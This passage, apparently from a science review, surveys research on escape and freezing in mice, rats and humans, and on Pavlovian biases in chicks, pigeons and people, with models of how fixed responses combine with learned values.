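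Newer recordings complicate the 2018 account. Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Primed to fire* (2026) reports work by Yaara Lefler and Tiago Branco, who both worked on the earlier study. They recorded electrical signals from inside single cells in the upper periaqueductal gray while mice escaped. The cells were so excitable that a tiny input made them fire, and some fired at a threat even when the mouse stayed put. Escapes differed from non-escapes in how many cells fired. The response was the same for sights and sounds, so by this stage the circuit no longer carries the identity of the threat.

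This seems to conflict with the 2018 conclusion that activity in this area reflects only the choice to escape. Both can hold if that conclusion applies to the population as a whole and not to each cell. The weak connection would then filter the signals, the inhibitory cells would adjust how easily those signals get through, and the mouse would run once enough cells had fired. Lefler and Branco don't yet know how many cells are needed. They suspect that hunger, surroundings and experience can change the number quickly, but they haven't yet tested this, and the work is a preprint.

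Mice can learn to avoid a place where their escape reflex was triggered, even if the alarm was false and the place is safe. In the 2018 study, seven mice repeatedly saw a high-contrast spot, which was only an image, in one part of the arena. The share of their time they spent there fell from 35% to 5%, and some later ran to the shelter with no spot overhead. Mice can also learn to stop fleeing from a harmless spot, which a later section covers.

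### Separate circuits for separate modes

If the modes are distinct, different cells should control them. The clearest evidence for this comes from comparing escape with freezing. Wang, Schuette and colleagues (2021), in *Dorsal premammillary projection to periaqueductal gray controls escape vigor*, studied a small group of cells in the hypothalamus that send signals to the upper side of the periaqueductal gray. They exposed mice to a live rat on a harness and, on other days, to a metal grid that had given them a single shock the day before. The cells became more active when the mice escaped and less active when they froze, and their combined activity predicted an escape several seconds before it began. Inhibiting the cells made the mice run more slowly from both the rat and the grid. Innate and learned threats therefore share at least part of one escape circuit, which is consistent with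 learning changing the trigger but not the response.

The same data give less support for a boundary between the other modes. The hypothalamic cells were also more active when mice stretched forward to inspect the threat, which the theory counts as pre-encounter behaviour. *Prefrontal control of superior colliculus modulates innate escape behavior following adversity* reports a similar overlap in the colliculus. Of the 1,115 cells in 31 mice that fired more around sudden accelerations, 864 did so during preventive escapes and 630 during reactive ones, so many must have been active in both. Mice that had received an inescapable shock kept a larger safety distance long afterwards. Experience seems to have changed when these mice fled, through cells that were already involved in fleeing.

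### The rat compared with a layered robot

Prescott and colleagues argue that the rat's defences form a layered control system much like the one Brooks built. At the bottom, the spinal cord withdraws a paw from something hot. The hindbrain adds startle, which tenses the muscles at a sudden noise. The midbrain and hypothalamus add freezing, flight and attack, and the amygdala lets learned signals trigger these defences. At the top, the frontal cortex can suppress a fear that is no longer warranted. Each layer responds to danger earlier than the one below it, and damage to a higher layer leaves the lower ones largely intact.

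The layers also interact in ways that Brooks's wires allowed. When a light that once preceded a shock makes a rat freeze, the amygdala is replacing a lower layer's usual input with its own, which Brooks called suppression. Inhibition occurs as well. In one experiment, rats took weeks to stop reacting to a tone that no longer predicted a shock. When researchers then damaged the frontal cortex, the reaction returned at full strength on the first trial. The cortex had been holding back a fear that was still there. As in Brooks's later robots, the higher layer had to keep sending its signal to stay in control.

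The comparison is weaker as an account of how the brain came to have layers. Brooks finished each layer and then left it alone, but evolution has changed the lower parts of the brain along with the upper ones. All vertebrates, including the earliest fossil fish with preserved braincases, have the same main brain divisions, so it's hard to show that evolution added them one at a time. A brain can have layers for other reasons, such as robustness to damage.

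The rat's forebrain can inhibit its midbrain defences, whereas no higher layer in Allen had a wire that could block the halt reflex. This inhibition makes the rat's defences more flexible, but it can also suppress them when the animal needs them.

The biggest mismatch with Brooks's architecture is in how behaviours compete for control. Prescott and colleagues propose that vertebrates also have a central switch, which Brooks's architecture lacks. They identify it as the *basal ganglia*, a group of structures deep in the brain. On their account, systems throughout the brain send the basal ganglia bids for control of the muscles, and the strongest bid wins. Defences can start with an advantage so that they win even on weak evidence. A central switch also needs fewer connections. If each of $n$ behaviours has to inhibit every other one directly, that takes $n(n-1)$ connections, while a central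 switch takes $2n$. For fifteen behaviours, as many as controlled Herbert's arm, that is 210 connections against 30. Adding a sixteenth takes 30 more connections with direct inhibition and two more with a central switch.

It is less clear whether a fast escape passes through this switch. The lesion of the striatum, which is part of the basal ganglia, suggests that it does. *Separation of Channels Subserving Approach and Avoidance/Escape* finds that, at least in rats, some of the colliculus's connections to the basal ganglia come only from the part of the colliculus that controls approach. It suggests that the periaqueductal gray and another brainstem area may supply the fast signals for escape. If so, the short midbrain pathway could start an escape while the basal ganglia help determine whether it continues or what it interrupts, but this is a guess.

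### What a fleeing mouse remembers

*Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour* (Evans, Stempel and colleagues, 2019) argues against treating escape as a fixed action that a strong enough stimulus releases. A mouse that knows of a shelter turns its head towards it and then runs straight there, even if this takes it closer to the threat. It remembers where the shelter is, so it doesn't need to see or smell it. If it knows of no shelter, it usually freezes. Rodents can learn within seconds that a shelter exists and change their defence accordingly.

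The review also draws on an economic account in which an animal flees once it would lose more by staying than by leaving. Squirrels let a predator come closer or flee sooner depending on how far they are from a refuge. Crayfish near food tend to freeze at a fast-approaching shape instead of flicking their tails, which would carry them away from the food. An animal may therefore detect a predator well before it runs.

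An animal seems to have too little time before a strike to work all this out. The review suggests that animals do much of the work in advance and store the result, so that a mouse exploring an arena keeps an up-to-date record of where to run. A very fast response can therefore be complex, and its speed alone doesn't show that it is hardwired.

Several parts of escape still appear to be fixed. Mice respond to looming shapes without having learned that they are dangerous, and even human infants react defensively to them. The midbrain pathway from detection to flight is also innate, as is the basic choice between freezing and running. Learning supplies the destination and can change the threshold for escape. Allen computed its heading from its latest sonar echoes, whereas a mouse's reflex layer sends it to a place it has learned about. This makes the override much more useful but also dependent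 on accurate memory. When experimenters moved the shelter, mice ran to where it had been and stopped.

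## People chased by a virtual predator

Researchers study how people respond to a predator by having them play games in which a virtual one chases them, and recording how brain activity and behaviour change as it gets close. In mice, researchers can find out which parts of the brain are needed for escape by silencing them while a threat approaches. They can't do that deep in the brain of a healthy person, and they can't expose people to a real predator.

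These games test what happens to deliberate choice when the virtual predator is close. One possibility is a *switch*, in which fixed midbrain responses replace planning once the threat is near enough. Another is a *blend*, in which both shape behaviour throughout and only their balance changes. A third is that people keep planning but have less time to do it. Early brain scans seemed to support a switch, but later behavioural experiments make a complete switch hard to believe.

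### A predator in a maze

In *When Fear Is Near*, Mobbs, Petrovic and colleagues (2007) scanned 14 volunteers while they steered a blue triangle through a maze. At first a grey circle wandered harmlessly around the maze. Then it flashed red to show that it had become a predator, and the volunteers learned whether being caught would mean one electric shock or three. The chase lasted between 16 and 32 seconds, but the volunteers didn't know how long it would be. On other trials they faced no shock and only copied the triangle's movements from a replay of an earlier chase.

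The scanner used *functional magnetic resonance imaging* (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. While the predator was far away, activity was higher in the *ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes that helps people compare options. As the predator closed in, activity rose in the periaqueductal gray, the midbrain area that launches freezing and flight in rodents. The three-shock predator activated the periaqueductal gray more than the one-shock predator did. The rise was also stronger in volunteers who reported more dread of capture or less confidence that they could escape.

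Mobbs and colleagues suggested that under extreme threat, the periaqueductal gray may inhibit slower, more complex control so that a fast, obligatory response can take over. But the game did not require such a response. The volunteers were still steering a triangle through a maze, which is a learned action, and they did not steer worse when more shocks were at stake. The three-shock predator caught them about as often as the one-shock predator (62.5% and 67% of the time). When they escaped, they had evaded the three-shock predator for 24 seconds, compared with 19 seconds for the one-shock predator.

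Parts of the prefrontal cortex, including some of the ventromedial area, were more active when the volunteers copied old movements in the replay trials than when they fled. Copying involves no escape planning, so some of the activity may reflect feeling safe rather than thinking ahead.

A follow-up by Mobbs, Marchant and colleagues, *From Threat to Fear* (2009), found a possible drawback of the shift. Players faced predators that were either likely or unlikely to catch them, and the study separated the period after a predator appeared from its attack. The period before the attack activated forebrain areas, including the hippocampus, which is important for memory. During the attack, players who made more movement errors when capture was likely also reported more panic, and these errors were associated with more midbrain activity. *Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active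 avoidance, and reward*, a 2025 review, adds that errors became more common when harm was imminent, and that these errors led to capture.

A reflex overriding learned control could have caused the errors, much as someone might fumble with a door key because a pursuer is right behind them. But the errors could also have caused panic, because a wrong turn lets the predator catch up. The forebrain also remained active during the attack, since one part of the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, was more active when capture was likely.

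### Choosing when to run

Biologists often measure an animal's caution by its *flight initiation distance*, how close it lets a threat come before it flees. In *How cognitive and reactive fear circuits optimize escape decisions in humans*, Qi, Hassabis and colleagues (2018) turned the trade-off between staying and fleeing into a game that 28 people played in a scanner.

In each of 96 trials, a predator crept along a runway towards the player and at some point sped up to attack. The player could press a button at any time to run for an exit. The longer they waited, the more money they earned, but if the predator caught them, they lost the money from that trial and usually received one or two shocks. The predator's colour indicated roughly how far away it would be when it attacked, and players had to learn this link from experience. Halfway through, the experimenters swapped the colours.

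Qi and colleagues call the predators that attacked from far away "fast" and those that attacked from close up "slow", but all of them moved at the same speeds, so "early" and "late" attackers are clearer names. Once an attack had started, escape was impossible. Quick reactions to the attack were therefore useless, and people escaped only if they had decided to flee before it began.

To judge how good these decisions were, the team compared them with those of an ideal player who learns each predator's habits and weighs the money against the shocks. In simplified form, the value of fleeing at distance $d$ is

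$$U(d) = P(A < d)\,M(d) - P(A \ge d)\,C$$

Here $A$ is the distance at which the predator attacks, $M(d)$ is the value of the money earned by waiting until it is $d$ away, and $C$ is how bad the shock is for that player. In an example with invented numbers, a predator attacks from 30 units away nine times in ten and from 50 units otherwise. Fleeing at 51 units is always safe and earns 29 points. Waiting until 31 units earns 49 points, but only nine times in ten. If a shock is as bad as losing 100 points, waiting is worth $0.9 \times 49 - 0.1 \times 100 = 34.1$ points, so the player should wait. If the penalty is two shocks and they are twice as bad as one, waiting is worth only 24.1 points, so the player should flee early.

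Real players fled earlier from late attackers when the shock was stronger. With early attackers, shock strength made no clear difference to when players fled. This is some evidence that urgency made their choices less flexible.

The scans showed a similar division. In the two seconds before players fled from early attackers, the periaqueductal gray and the *midcingulate cortex*, which helps connect information about rewards and threats to movement, were more active than in a control condition with no money or shock. Qi and colleagues call these areas part of a "reactive fear" circuit. With late attackers, the hippocampus, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex were more active, and they assign these to a "cognitive fear" circuit. According to Caltech's announcement of the study, activity in one circuit rose while activity in the other fell.

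Both circuits were associated with good decisions. Players came closer to the ideal choice against early attackers when the midcingulate cortex was more active, and against late attackers when the hippocampus was more active. This is evidence against a simple account in which the reactive circuit overrides good judgment. The circuit was active while players were choosing when to press a button, a choice they had learned to make. Early attackers were also generally further away than late ones when players pressed the button, because players had to leave before the attack began. So the periaqueductal gray responded to something more like urgency than closeness on the screen.

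### Thirteen threats and a shelter

People who can only press a single button have little chance to show how flexible they are. In *Functional sophistication in human escape*, Sporrer, Brookes and colleagues (2023) put 59 people in virtual reality headsets and let them move freely around a real 5-by-10-metre space. They picked fruit from a bush, with a shelter five metres behind it. Over two experiments they met 13 natural threats, including an elephant, a bear, a dog, a hostile person and a rolling rock. If a threat touched them, the display turned red, they heard an unpleasantly loud noise and they lost the fruit they had just picked.

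The designers controlled imminence by setting how long a person could wait before it was too late to run. For a threat faster than the person, this time was

$$T = \frac{D}{v} - \frac{5}{2}$$

where $D$ is the threat's starting distance from the shelter in metres and $v$ is its speed in metres per second. The last term is the 2.5 seconds a person needs to cover five metres at two metres per second. An animal running at 10 metres per second would have to start 40 metres from the shelter to leave 1.5 seconds, and 75 metres away to leave 5 seconds. These were the two times the experiments used. Because the designers set $T$ in advance, their measure of imminence did not depend on how people behaved.

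When attacked, people started moving after about 1.2 seconds if they had little time and after more than 2.5 seconds if they had longer. They also took account of what the threat would do next. Because a rock can't chase them, they watched it for more than four seconds before moving when they had five seconds available, about 1.5 seconds longer than they waited with other threats.

Half of the threats turned aside partway through their approach, and people often abandoned escapes from these threats. In the first experiment, people stopped before reaching the shelter in 64% of escapes from fast threats that turned aside, compared with 14% when the attack continued. The gap was smaller in the second experiment, at 37% against 23%. Between a quarter and two fifths of the abandoned escapes from threats that turned aside had begun before the turn, so people were changing their decisions while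 running.

### Removing the reason to flee

In their second experiment, Sporrer and colleagues tested whether the sight of a charging animal is enough to trigger flight, or whether people flee because they expect to be safer in the shelter. If the sight alone triggers flight, people should run even when running gains them nothing, whereas people who flee for safety should stop as soon as they know they are already safe. The 30 participants faced a virtual panther, an animal none of them had encountered before.

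In some rounds, a force shield surrounded the participants and then became invisible. They had learned in a tutorial without the panther that objects could not get through the shield. The first time the panther attacked them inside it, only 3.3% fled to the shelter, compared with 80% when they had no shield. They could not have learned from earlier attacks inside the shield that fleeing was unnecessary, so they must have used what they knew about it from the tutorial.

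In another test, a sign told people that the panthers in this round would stop if they raised both hands. Nobody ran for the shelter the first time, whereas 86.7% did when there was no such sign. Later, when a panther trapped people in a gorge with no shelter, 26.7% raised their hands, although nobody had told them it would work there.

Other reactions persisted inside the shield. People picked fruit about a quarter more slowly after the panther appeared than when there was no threat, and moved their heads nearly twice as much to look around. Sporrer and colleagues conclude that simpler mechanisms, which don't take full account of whether an action is still useful, may control these behaviours. However, a person who sees a panther run at an invisible shield for the first time has good reason to check that the shield works, and it's hard to watch a panther and pick fruit at the same time.

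People could also learn not to look at the threat. In a third test, turning the head towards the panther set off a deadly magical force, and people had to work out which movement was killing them. The force killed them in 90% of first rounds and 18.5% of seventh rounds. Even the 40% who could not name the movement afterwards died much less often by the end. If looking at a threat begins as a fixed response, these people learned to suppress it within a few minutes.

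These tests are strong evidence against a fixed flight response at the speeds involved, which were not very high. A limit of 1.5 seconds is many times longer than a spinal reflex takes to start, and leaves time for a deliberate decision. People also knew about the shield or the raised hands before the panther appeared, so they could have decided in advance not to run. Evans and colleagues compare such stored decisions to the rules of thumb people use when they can't work everything out. The broken-off escapes are better evidence of decisions made during an attack. Nobody has repeated the three tests with new participants.

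### What a shift in brain activity can show

Scans that record activity changing in two brain areas as a threat approaches can't by themselves show that one area has disabled the other. The prefrontal cortex might become less active near a predator because the midbrain inhibits it, or because there are fewer options left to compare. The blood-oxygen signal also lags several seconds behind nerve cell activity, so it would blur a switch in control that took a fraction of a second.

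The shift does not appear in every experiment. Vieira and Olsson (2022), in *Neural defensive circuits underlie helping under threat in humans*, scanned 49 people who could help someone else avoid a shock at the risk of being shocked themselves. They predicted that the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, which they assigned to the reactive circuit, would be more active when the shock was imminent, but both were more active when it was further off. When people had to decide early, higher activity in the insula, part of the anterior cingulate and the periaqueductal gray was associated with deciding to help. If the reactive circuit only triggered escape, its activity should not make people more willing to accept a risk for someone else.

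A study with a real animal also found only half of the expected pattern. Seppälä, Putkinen and colleagues (2025), in *Endogenous opioid system modulates proximal and distal threat signals*, scanned 33 women with a strong fear of snakes while an experimenter held a live constrictor at different distances. As the snake came closer, activity rose in the brainstem and in areas that prepare movement. No area became more active as the snake moved away, so there was no sign of the prefrontal cortex taking over at a distance. The women had to lie still throughout, which may have left them with nothing to plan. Their brain responses also weakened during the experiment, so even a reaction to a real snake changes with experience.

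To show that one brain area controls another, researchers have to interfere with the controlling area or study people in whom it is damaged. Mobbs and colleagues note that electrical stimulation of the periaqueductal gray can cause fear and anxiety in people. This shows that the area can help produce these states, but not that it shuts down planning. *Human threat circuits* (Bertram, Hoffmann Ayala and colleagues, 2023) cites studies of people and rats with damage to the basolateral amygdala, a part of the forebrain. These studies suggest that the basolateral amygdala is needed to switch from passive defence to escape. If so, the forebrain helps start a fast escape and doesn't just stop controlling behaviour when one begins. Qi and colleagues call for experiments with drugs or magnetic stimulation to test what their two circuits do.

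All of this evidence is limited because it comes from games. The shocks in the flight-distance study were unpleasant but not painful, and people in the virtual field faced only a red screen and a loud noise. In *Investigation of human defence responses in a virtual reality environment* (Maithani and Asthana, 2026), 39 people met an attacker in a city on a computer screen and pressed one key to fight or another to flee. Most chose to fight, even when they had room to run. Maithani and Asthana think this may be because losing had no consequences. The virtual field was more convincing, since people sometimes shrieked at the animals, but a mild penalty may still be too weak to set off a response that would override a plan.

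### A blend, with planning in charge of flight

When a threat leaves people at least a second and a half to react, the human evidence best fits a blend of fixed responses and planning, with planning mostly controlling whether they run. If a fixed tendency to flee had a large weight in the weighted sum from the first section, many people would have run from the panther even inside the shield. Almost nobody did, so that tendency must have had little weight in the decision. It may have more weight in where people look and whether they keep gathering food.

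Fixed responses can also help a learned action instead of competing with it. Stegmann and Gamer (2026), in *Electrocortical and Physiological Correlates of Memory and Attention*, had 60 people wait for a shock that they could sometimes avoid by pressing a key fast enough. While they waited for an avoidable shock, their hearts slowed, their gaze stayed near the centre of the screen and their brain activity showed signs of closer visual attention. This pattern resembles freezing in animals, and earlier experiments linked it to faster key presses, so it seems to have prepared people for the key press they had chosen to make.

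None of this rules out a switch at shorter times. People let go of a hot pan before they can decide to, and a threat about to make contact might trigger a similar response in the midbrain. The movement errors in the maze may be an early sign of it. Experimenters could repeat the force-shield test with a panther that arrives in half a second. If people who know they are safe still jump or run, the fixed response has overridden their plan.

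## Chicks, pigeons and people whose fixed responses cost them reward

People inside the force shield gained nothing by fleeing, and almost none of them fled. In a harder test, the animal loses something every time it makes the fixed response, over enough trials to give it plenty of chances to learn. Psychologists have mostly run such tests with food, so the best-known cases involve approach rather than danger. They show that a fixed response can resist learning, but not how strongly a defensive response would resist it.

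### A food cup that moves away

In *An approach through the looking-glass*, Hershberger (1986) tested 40 hungry chicks in a straight runway with a food cup they had already learned to eat from. Photocells tracked each chick, and a motor moved the cup in the same direction as the chick walked. For 20 of the chicks, the cup moved twice as far as they did. If one of these chicks started 10 cm from the cup and walked 10 cm towards it, the cup ended up 20 cm away. If the chick walked 10 cm the other way, the cup caught up with it. For the other 20, the cup moved only half as far as the chick, so walking towards it worked but took longer.

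Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the cup in each trial. For half of each group, only the cup moved, and for the other half, everything the chick could see moved with the cup.

| What moved | Success when the chick had to walk towards the cup | Success when the chick had to walk away |
|---|---|---|
| The cup alone | 99% | 35% |
| The cup and the surroundings | 94% | 22% |

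The chicks that had to walk away from the cup mostly chased it along the runway. They began 7.6 cm from it and moved to a more distant start only after four successes in a row, so a chick that kept failing only had to back up less than 8 cm. When Hershberger switched the motor off, every group reached the cup on at least 96% of trials.

Later researchers, including Dorfman and Gershman, took this as a Pavlovian response to food that learning could not overcome. Hershberger instead thought that a chick walks in whatever way should make the cup look closer, and that the motor had reversed the effect of its steps, so every correction made the error larger. Drivers whose steering was secretly reversed would swerve off the road for the same reason, without any inborn urge to swerve. Both explanations predict that the chicks will chase the cup, so the experiment can't show which is right.

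### Pigeons that peck away their food

Experiments with pigeons avoid this problem because nothing moves. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* describes how Brown and Jenkins began them in 1968. A *key*, a small disc that a pigeon can peck, lit up shortly before grain arrived in a feeder. The grain came whatever the pigeon did, yet 68 of 70 pigeons pecked the key at some point in 160 trials. Most first pecked it between the 20th and 40th trials.

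In 1969, Williams and Williams changed one rule so that a peck turned off the light and cancelled the food. The best policy was then to leave the key alone. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* (Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi, 2014) reports that most of the pigeons kept pecking, though less than before, and lost a significant amount of food as a result.

Schwartz and Williams, in *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, gave pigeons a red key on which pecking cancelled the food and a white key on which pecking made no difference. They matched how often food followed each colour. All eight pigeons pecked the red key less than the white one, so each had learned something about what pecking did, but they still pecked the red key.

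The pecking movement itself seems to develop without reward. Woodruff and Starr (1978), in *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*, force-fed chicks from hatching so they could never approach or peck at food. The chicks still approached a lit key that came before food or water, and made feeding or drinking movements at it. They did not do this when the key came before sand. This is a Pavlovian response in the first section's sense, with a learned trigger and a fixed form.

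How long pigeons persist is less certain. Sanabria and colleagues later found much less of the pecking that lost them food, in a procedure where the key stayed lit after a peck. Lesaint and colleagues suggest that the birds may also have differed, with some much more attracted than others to a light that predicts food. Their simulation reproduced both results when they varied the strength of this attraction. But they chose its settings by hand, so it shows only that this explanation could account for the results.

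Some pigeons also avoided losing reward by redirecting the reflex. When a second lit key was available and pecking it did no harm, birds that could not stop pecking pecked that key instead.

Performance can also get worse with practice. *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will* (Dayan, Niv and colleagues, 2006) describes animals that Breland and Breland trained to drop an object into a chute for food. The animals did this well at first, but later they could not let go of the object, apparently because it had come to predict food.

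### When the fixed response is a defence

Researchers have rarely set up such a direct conflict with danger. One reason, as Dayan and colleagues point out, is that food almost always makes an animal approach, whereas danger can make it withdraw, freeze or fight, so an experimenter has no single response to penalise. They do mention squirrel monkeys that tended to bite a restraining leash more when experimenters punished them for biting it.

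In 1970 the psychologist Robert Bolles argued that animals readily learn to avoid harm only through responses already in their defensive repertoire. On this view, a rat should quickly learn to run out of a box to avoid a shock, because running is one of its defences. It should have much more trouble learning to press a lever to avoid the shock, even if it regularly presses levers for food. A later section covers the reverse problem, in which rats must stop freezing to avoid a shock.

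*Maintenance Of Keypecking In Pigeons* (1973) reports a comparison that fits Bolles's argument. A lit key came before either food or a shock, and a peck cancelled whichever was due. When the shock was strong, the pigeons did not peck, and when it was weak, they pecked on about half the trials. The experimenters then used one key colour for food and another for shock. A peck still cancelled either outcome, but the pigeons pecked on food trials and lost the food, and did not peck on shock trials and so received the shocks.

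This makes pecking a hard way for a pigeon to avoid a shock, but the experiment compared shock with food, so it does not show that one of the pigeon's natural defensive responses would have been easy. An experiment with people compared an easy and a hard way of avoiding the same loss.

### Pressing and holding back

In *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment* (Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues, 2012), 47 adults learned what to do after seeing each of four abstract images. After the image, a circle appeared on one side of a screen, and people could press a button for that side or do nothing. Two of the images gave them a chance to win £1, and the other two a chance to avoid losing £1. Within each pair, one image required a press and the other required holding back. The right choice gave the better outcome 80% of the time and the wrong one 20% of the time. People saw each image 60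 times.

| What the image required | Fixed tendency | How well people learned |
|---|---|---|
| Press to win | Helps, because expected reward encourages action | Better than pressing to avoid a loss |
| Press to avoid a loss | Hinders, because expected loss discourages action | Worse than pressing to win |
| Hold back to win | Hinders | Worse than holding back to avoid a loss |
| Hold back to avoid a loss | Helps | Better than holding back to win |

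Across all four images combined, people learned equally well from gains and losses. They were better at pressing than at holding back, but this can't explain why which outcome they learned better from depended on whether they had to press or hold back.

*The Neural Correlates of Individual Differences in Reinforcement Learning* reports accuracy in a similar task with money and painful shocks. People got 81.1% of trials right when they had to press to win money, the highest of the four conditions, and 65.1% when they had to avoid pressing to win, the lowest. Accuracy in the two conditions where people tried to avoid a shock fell in between.

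These errors are surprisingly common for a task with only four rules. Guitart-Masip and colleagues counted people as successful learners if they got at least 80% right for every image in the second half of the experiment and at least 60% right overall. Only 26 of 47 people did. Two people almost never held back to win, although they got more than 80% right in each of the other three conditions.

Among participants scanned during the task, successful learners had more activity in the inferior frontal gyrus when the correct response to an image was to hold back. This area, at the side of the frontal lobes, helps stop a movement that is already likely. The successful learners may have been suppressing the fixed response, though a scan can't show that this activity caused their success.

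Yamamori and Robinson (2023), in *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety*, review evidence that people find it harder to act to prevent a future harm but easier to act to escape a present one. This resembles how rats switch from freezing to fleeing as a threat gets closer. The bias against acting is stronger in people with clinically significant anxiety, especially when they might receive a shock.

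### Adding a fixed tendency to learned values

Dayan and colleagues built a model of how a pigeon can learn that pecking loses food and still peck. It uses a weighted sum, like the one in the first section. The bird learns a value $Q$ for each action, and it separately learns $v$, the average reward that follows the lit key. The fixed tendency then pushes it towards pecking in proportion to $v$:

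$$P(\text{hold back}) = \sigma\Bigl(\mu\bigl[(1-\omega)(Q_{\text{hold back}} - Q_{\text{peck}}) - \omega v\bigr]\Bigr)$$

Here $\omega$, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the fixed tendency, and $\mu$ sets how consistently the bird takes the action with the higher total. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns the result into a probability, and a result of zero gives 50%.

Suppose the bird has learned the correct values, 1 for holding back and 0 for pecking, and that $\mu = 5$ and $\omega = 0.8$. The learned difference contributes $0.2 \times 1 = 0.2$ in favour of holding back. If the bird has recently held back on 90% of trials, $v$ is 0.9, and the fixed tendency contributes $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$ in favour of pecking. The bird then has only a 7% chance of holding back on the next trial. When it pecks, it loses food, so $v$ falls. Once $v$ reaches 0.1, the fixed tendency contributes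 only 0.08, and the chance of holding back is 65%.

The two effects balance when the bird holds back on about 38% of trials, or about 95% with $\omega = 0.2$. In this model the bird never loses its knowledge that holding back is better, but the bias interferes with acting on that knowledge, most strongly when the bird has been doing well.

Dayan and colleagues mention a similar failure in dogs that Wolfgang Köhler tested with food behind a fence. The dogs ran around the fence and ate the food when he released them far from it, but ran straight at the fence when he released them close to the food.

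The same kind of model behaves differently when the outcome is a loss. Guitart-Masip and colleagues gave each action a score:

$$W_{\text{press}} = Q_{\text{press}} + b + \pi V, \qquad W_{\text{hold back}} = Q_{\text{hold back}}$$

$V$ is the average outcome that follows the image, $\pi$ is the strength of the Pavlovian tendency, and $b$ is a constant preference for pressing. This model explained people's choices best of the six the team compared, after allowing for its extra complexity. One of the others gave gains and losses separate weights but had no Pavlovian term.

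For example, suppose one image requires a press to avoid losing £1. Pressing still loses the money on 20% of trials and holding back loses it on 80%, so their values are −0.2 and −0.8. For simplicity, this example uses $b = 0$ and $\pi = 1$. Someone who has mostly held back has a $V$ near −0.8. Pressing then scores $-0.2 - 0.8 = -1.0$, which is worse than the −0.8 for holding back, so they go on holding back. Someone who has mostly pressed has a $V$ near −0.2. Pressing then scores −0.4, which is better than −0.8, so they go on pressing.

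Two people with the same bias can therefore end up with opposite habits, depending on their early choices. With these numbers, someone who starts out pressing on more than a third of trials comes to press more often, and someone who starts below that comes to press less. Real choices vary more than this calculation assumes, so someone stuck in the habit of not pressing might press by chance and escape it. The constant preference for pressing would also help, and people in the experiment pressed more than half the time at the start. But when danger is involved, success weakens the bias, whereas the pigeon's success in getting food strengthens it.

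A bias can also prevent people from learning the correct values. Guitart-Masip and colleagues suggest that some people who won early by pressing never tried holding back. For the image where holding back was the correct way to win a reward, pressing still earned a reward on 20% of trials, enough to keep expected reward above zero and encourage more pressing.

### Learning whether actions matter

In these models, the weight of the fixed tendency stays the same. Dorfman and Gershman propose that the brain adjusts this weight according to how much control a person seems to have over rewards. If actions don't affect rewards, learning a separate value for each action has no benefit and makes the estimates less reliable, because each value is based on fewer trials and a run of luck can distort it more.

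Dorfman and Gershman tested this in two online experiments in which people learned whether to press a key for each of three coloured shapes. Pressing earned a reward on 75% of trials for one shape, and holding back did so for another. For the third shape, a decoy, pressing earned a reward on 80% of trials in the high-control condition. In the low-control condition, pressing and holding back each earned a reward on 50% of the decoy's trials. They measured the bias as accuracy on the shape that required pressing minus accuracy on the one that required holding back.

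The brain's supposed calculation starts with two predictions. One, $\hat\theta_s$, is the chance of reward given only the shape $s$. The other, $\hat\theta_{sa}$, is the chance given both the shape and the action $a$. After each outcome, with $r = 1$ for a reward and $r = 0$ for none, the model updates a running score $L$ and turns it into a weight:

$$\Delta L = r\ln\frac{\hat\theta_s}{\hat\theta_{sa}} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-\hat\theta_s}{1-\hat\theta_{sa}}, \qquad w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-L}}$$

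The weight $w$ of the Pavlovian tendency is the estimated probability that rewards are uncontrollable. It starts at 0.62. Suppose a person expects a reward 50% of the time from a shape but 75% of the time if they press. If they press and win, the prediction that included the action was better, so $L$ falls by $\ln(0.75/0.5) = 0.41$ and $w$ drops to 0.52. If the two predictions agree, $L$ doesn't change.

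In the theory, all three shapes share one weight, so an uncontrollable decoy should strengthen the bias on the other two. It did in both experiments, but the effect was small (0.31 and 0.18 standard deviations). The bias also shrank with practice, as predicted, and a model with a changing weight fitted people's choices better than one with a fixed weight.

The samples may not represent the people with the strongest biases. Dorfman and Gershman excluded about three in ten of their recruits, including anyone who got less than 30% right in any one condition. That rule removed anyone who pressed on more than 70% of the trials that required holding back. They also acknowledge that part of the bias may come from a learning effect that their model doesn't include. In a 2017 study, Swart and colleagues found that people learn faster from a reward for acting than from a reward for holding back.

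The experiments involved only rewards. Dorfman and Gershman expect that uncontrollable punishment would make people hold back more, and they connect this to *learned helplessness*, in which animals given inescapable shocks later fail to learn to escape. Their equations suggest this could last because an agent that always holds back bases its two predictions on the same trials. The predictions come to agree, so $L$ stops changing, and the agent gets no evidence that acting would help. Controllability is one possible signal for setting such a weight, and the next section describes a fear model that uses uncertainty.

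### Good bets in the right environment

Dayan and colleagues argue that fixed responses deserve a high weight because evolution has presumably shaped them to work. Outside a laboratory, food rarely retreats at twice the speed of the animal approaching it, and pecking at a sign of grain rarely makes the grain disappear. The experimenters chose these arrangements so that a normally useful response would lose the animal food.

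The same bias speeds up learning when it favours the right action. Pigeons start pecking a lit key reliably sooner when food follows the light whether or not they peck than when they have to peck to get it.

This argument supports starting with a strong bias better than it supports keeping one. Under Dorfman and Gershman's reasoning, the flexible system should always take control once it has enough data, because luck then distorts its estimates less. Yet Hershberger's chicks were still failing on most trials over ten days, and many people had not learned all four rules after seeing each image 60 times. Dayan and colleagues suggest that the weight may be set largely by evolution and change little within a lifetime. If so, an animal in an unusual environment could keep losing reward because of a response that helped its ancestors. None of these experiments measured how often the responses help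 in the wild, so apart from the faster pecking, the case that they are usually beneficial rests mostly on plausibility.

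## A fear signal weighted by uncertainty

A fixed tendency to withdraw from danger helps an agent most in an unfamiliar place, where its policy has learned little. Once the agent knows the place well, the same tendency mostly reduces its reward. The agent might therefore do best if the tendency has a high weight at first and a lower one as the agent's predictions improve. In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025) built a model of fear with such a weight, ran it in simulated mazes and fitted it to the choices of 28 people.

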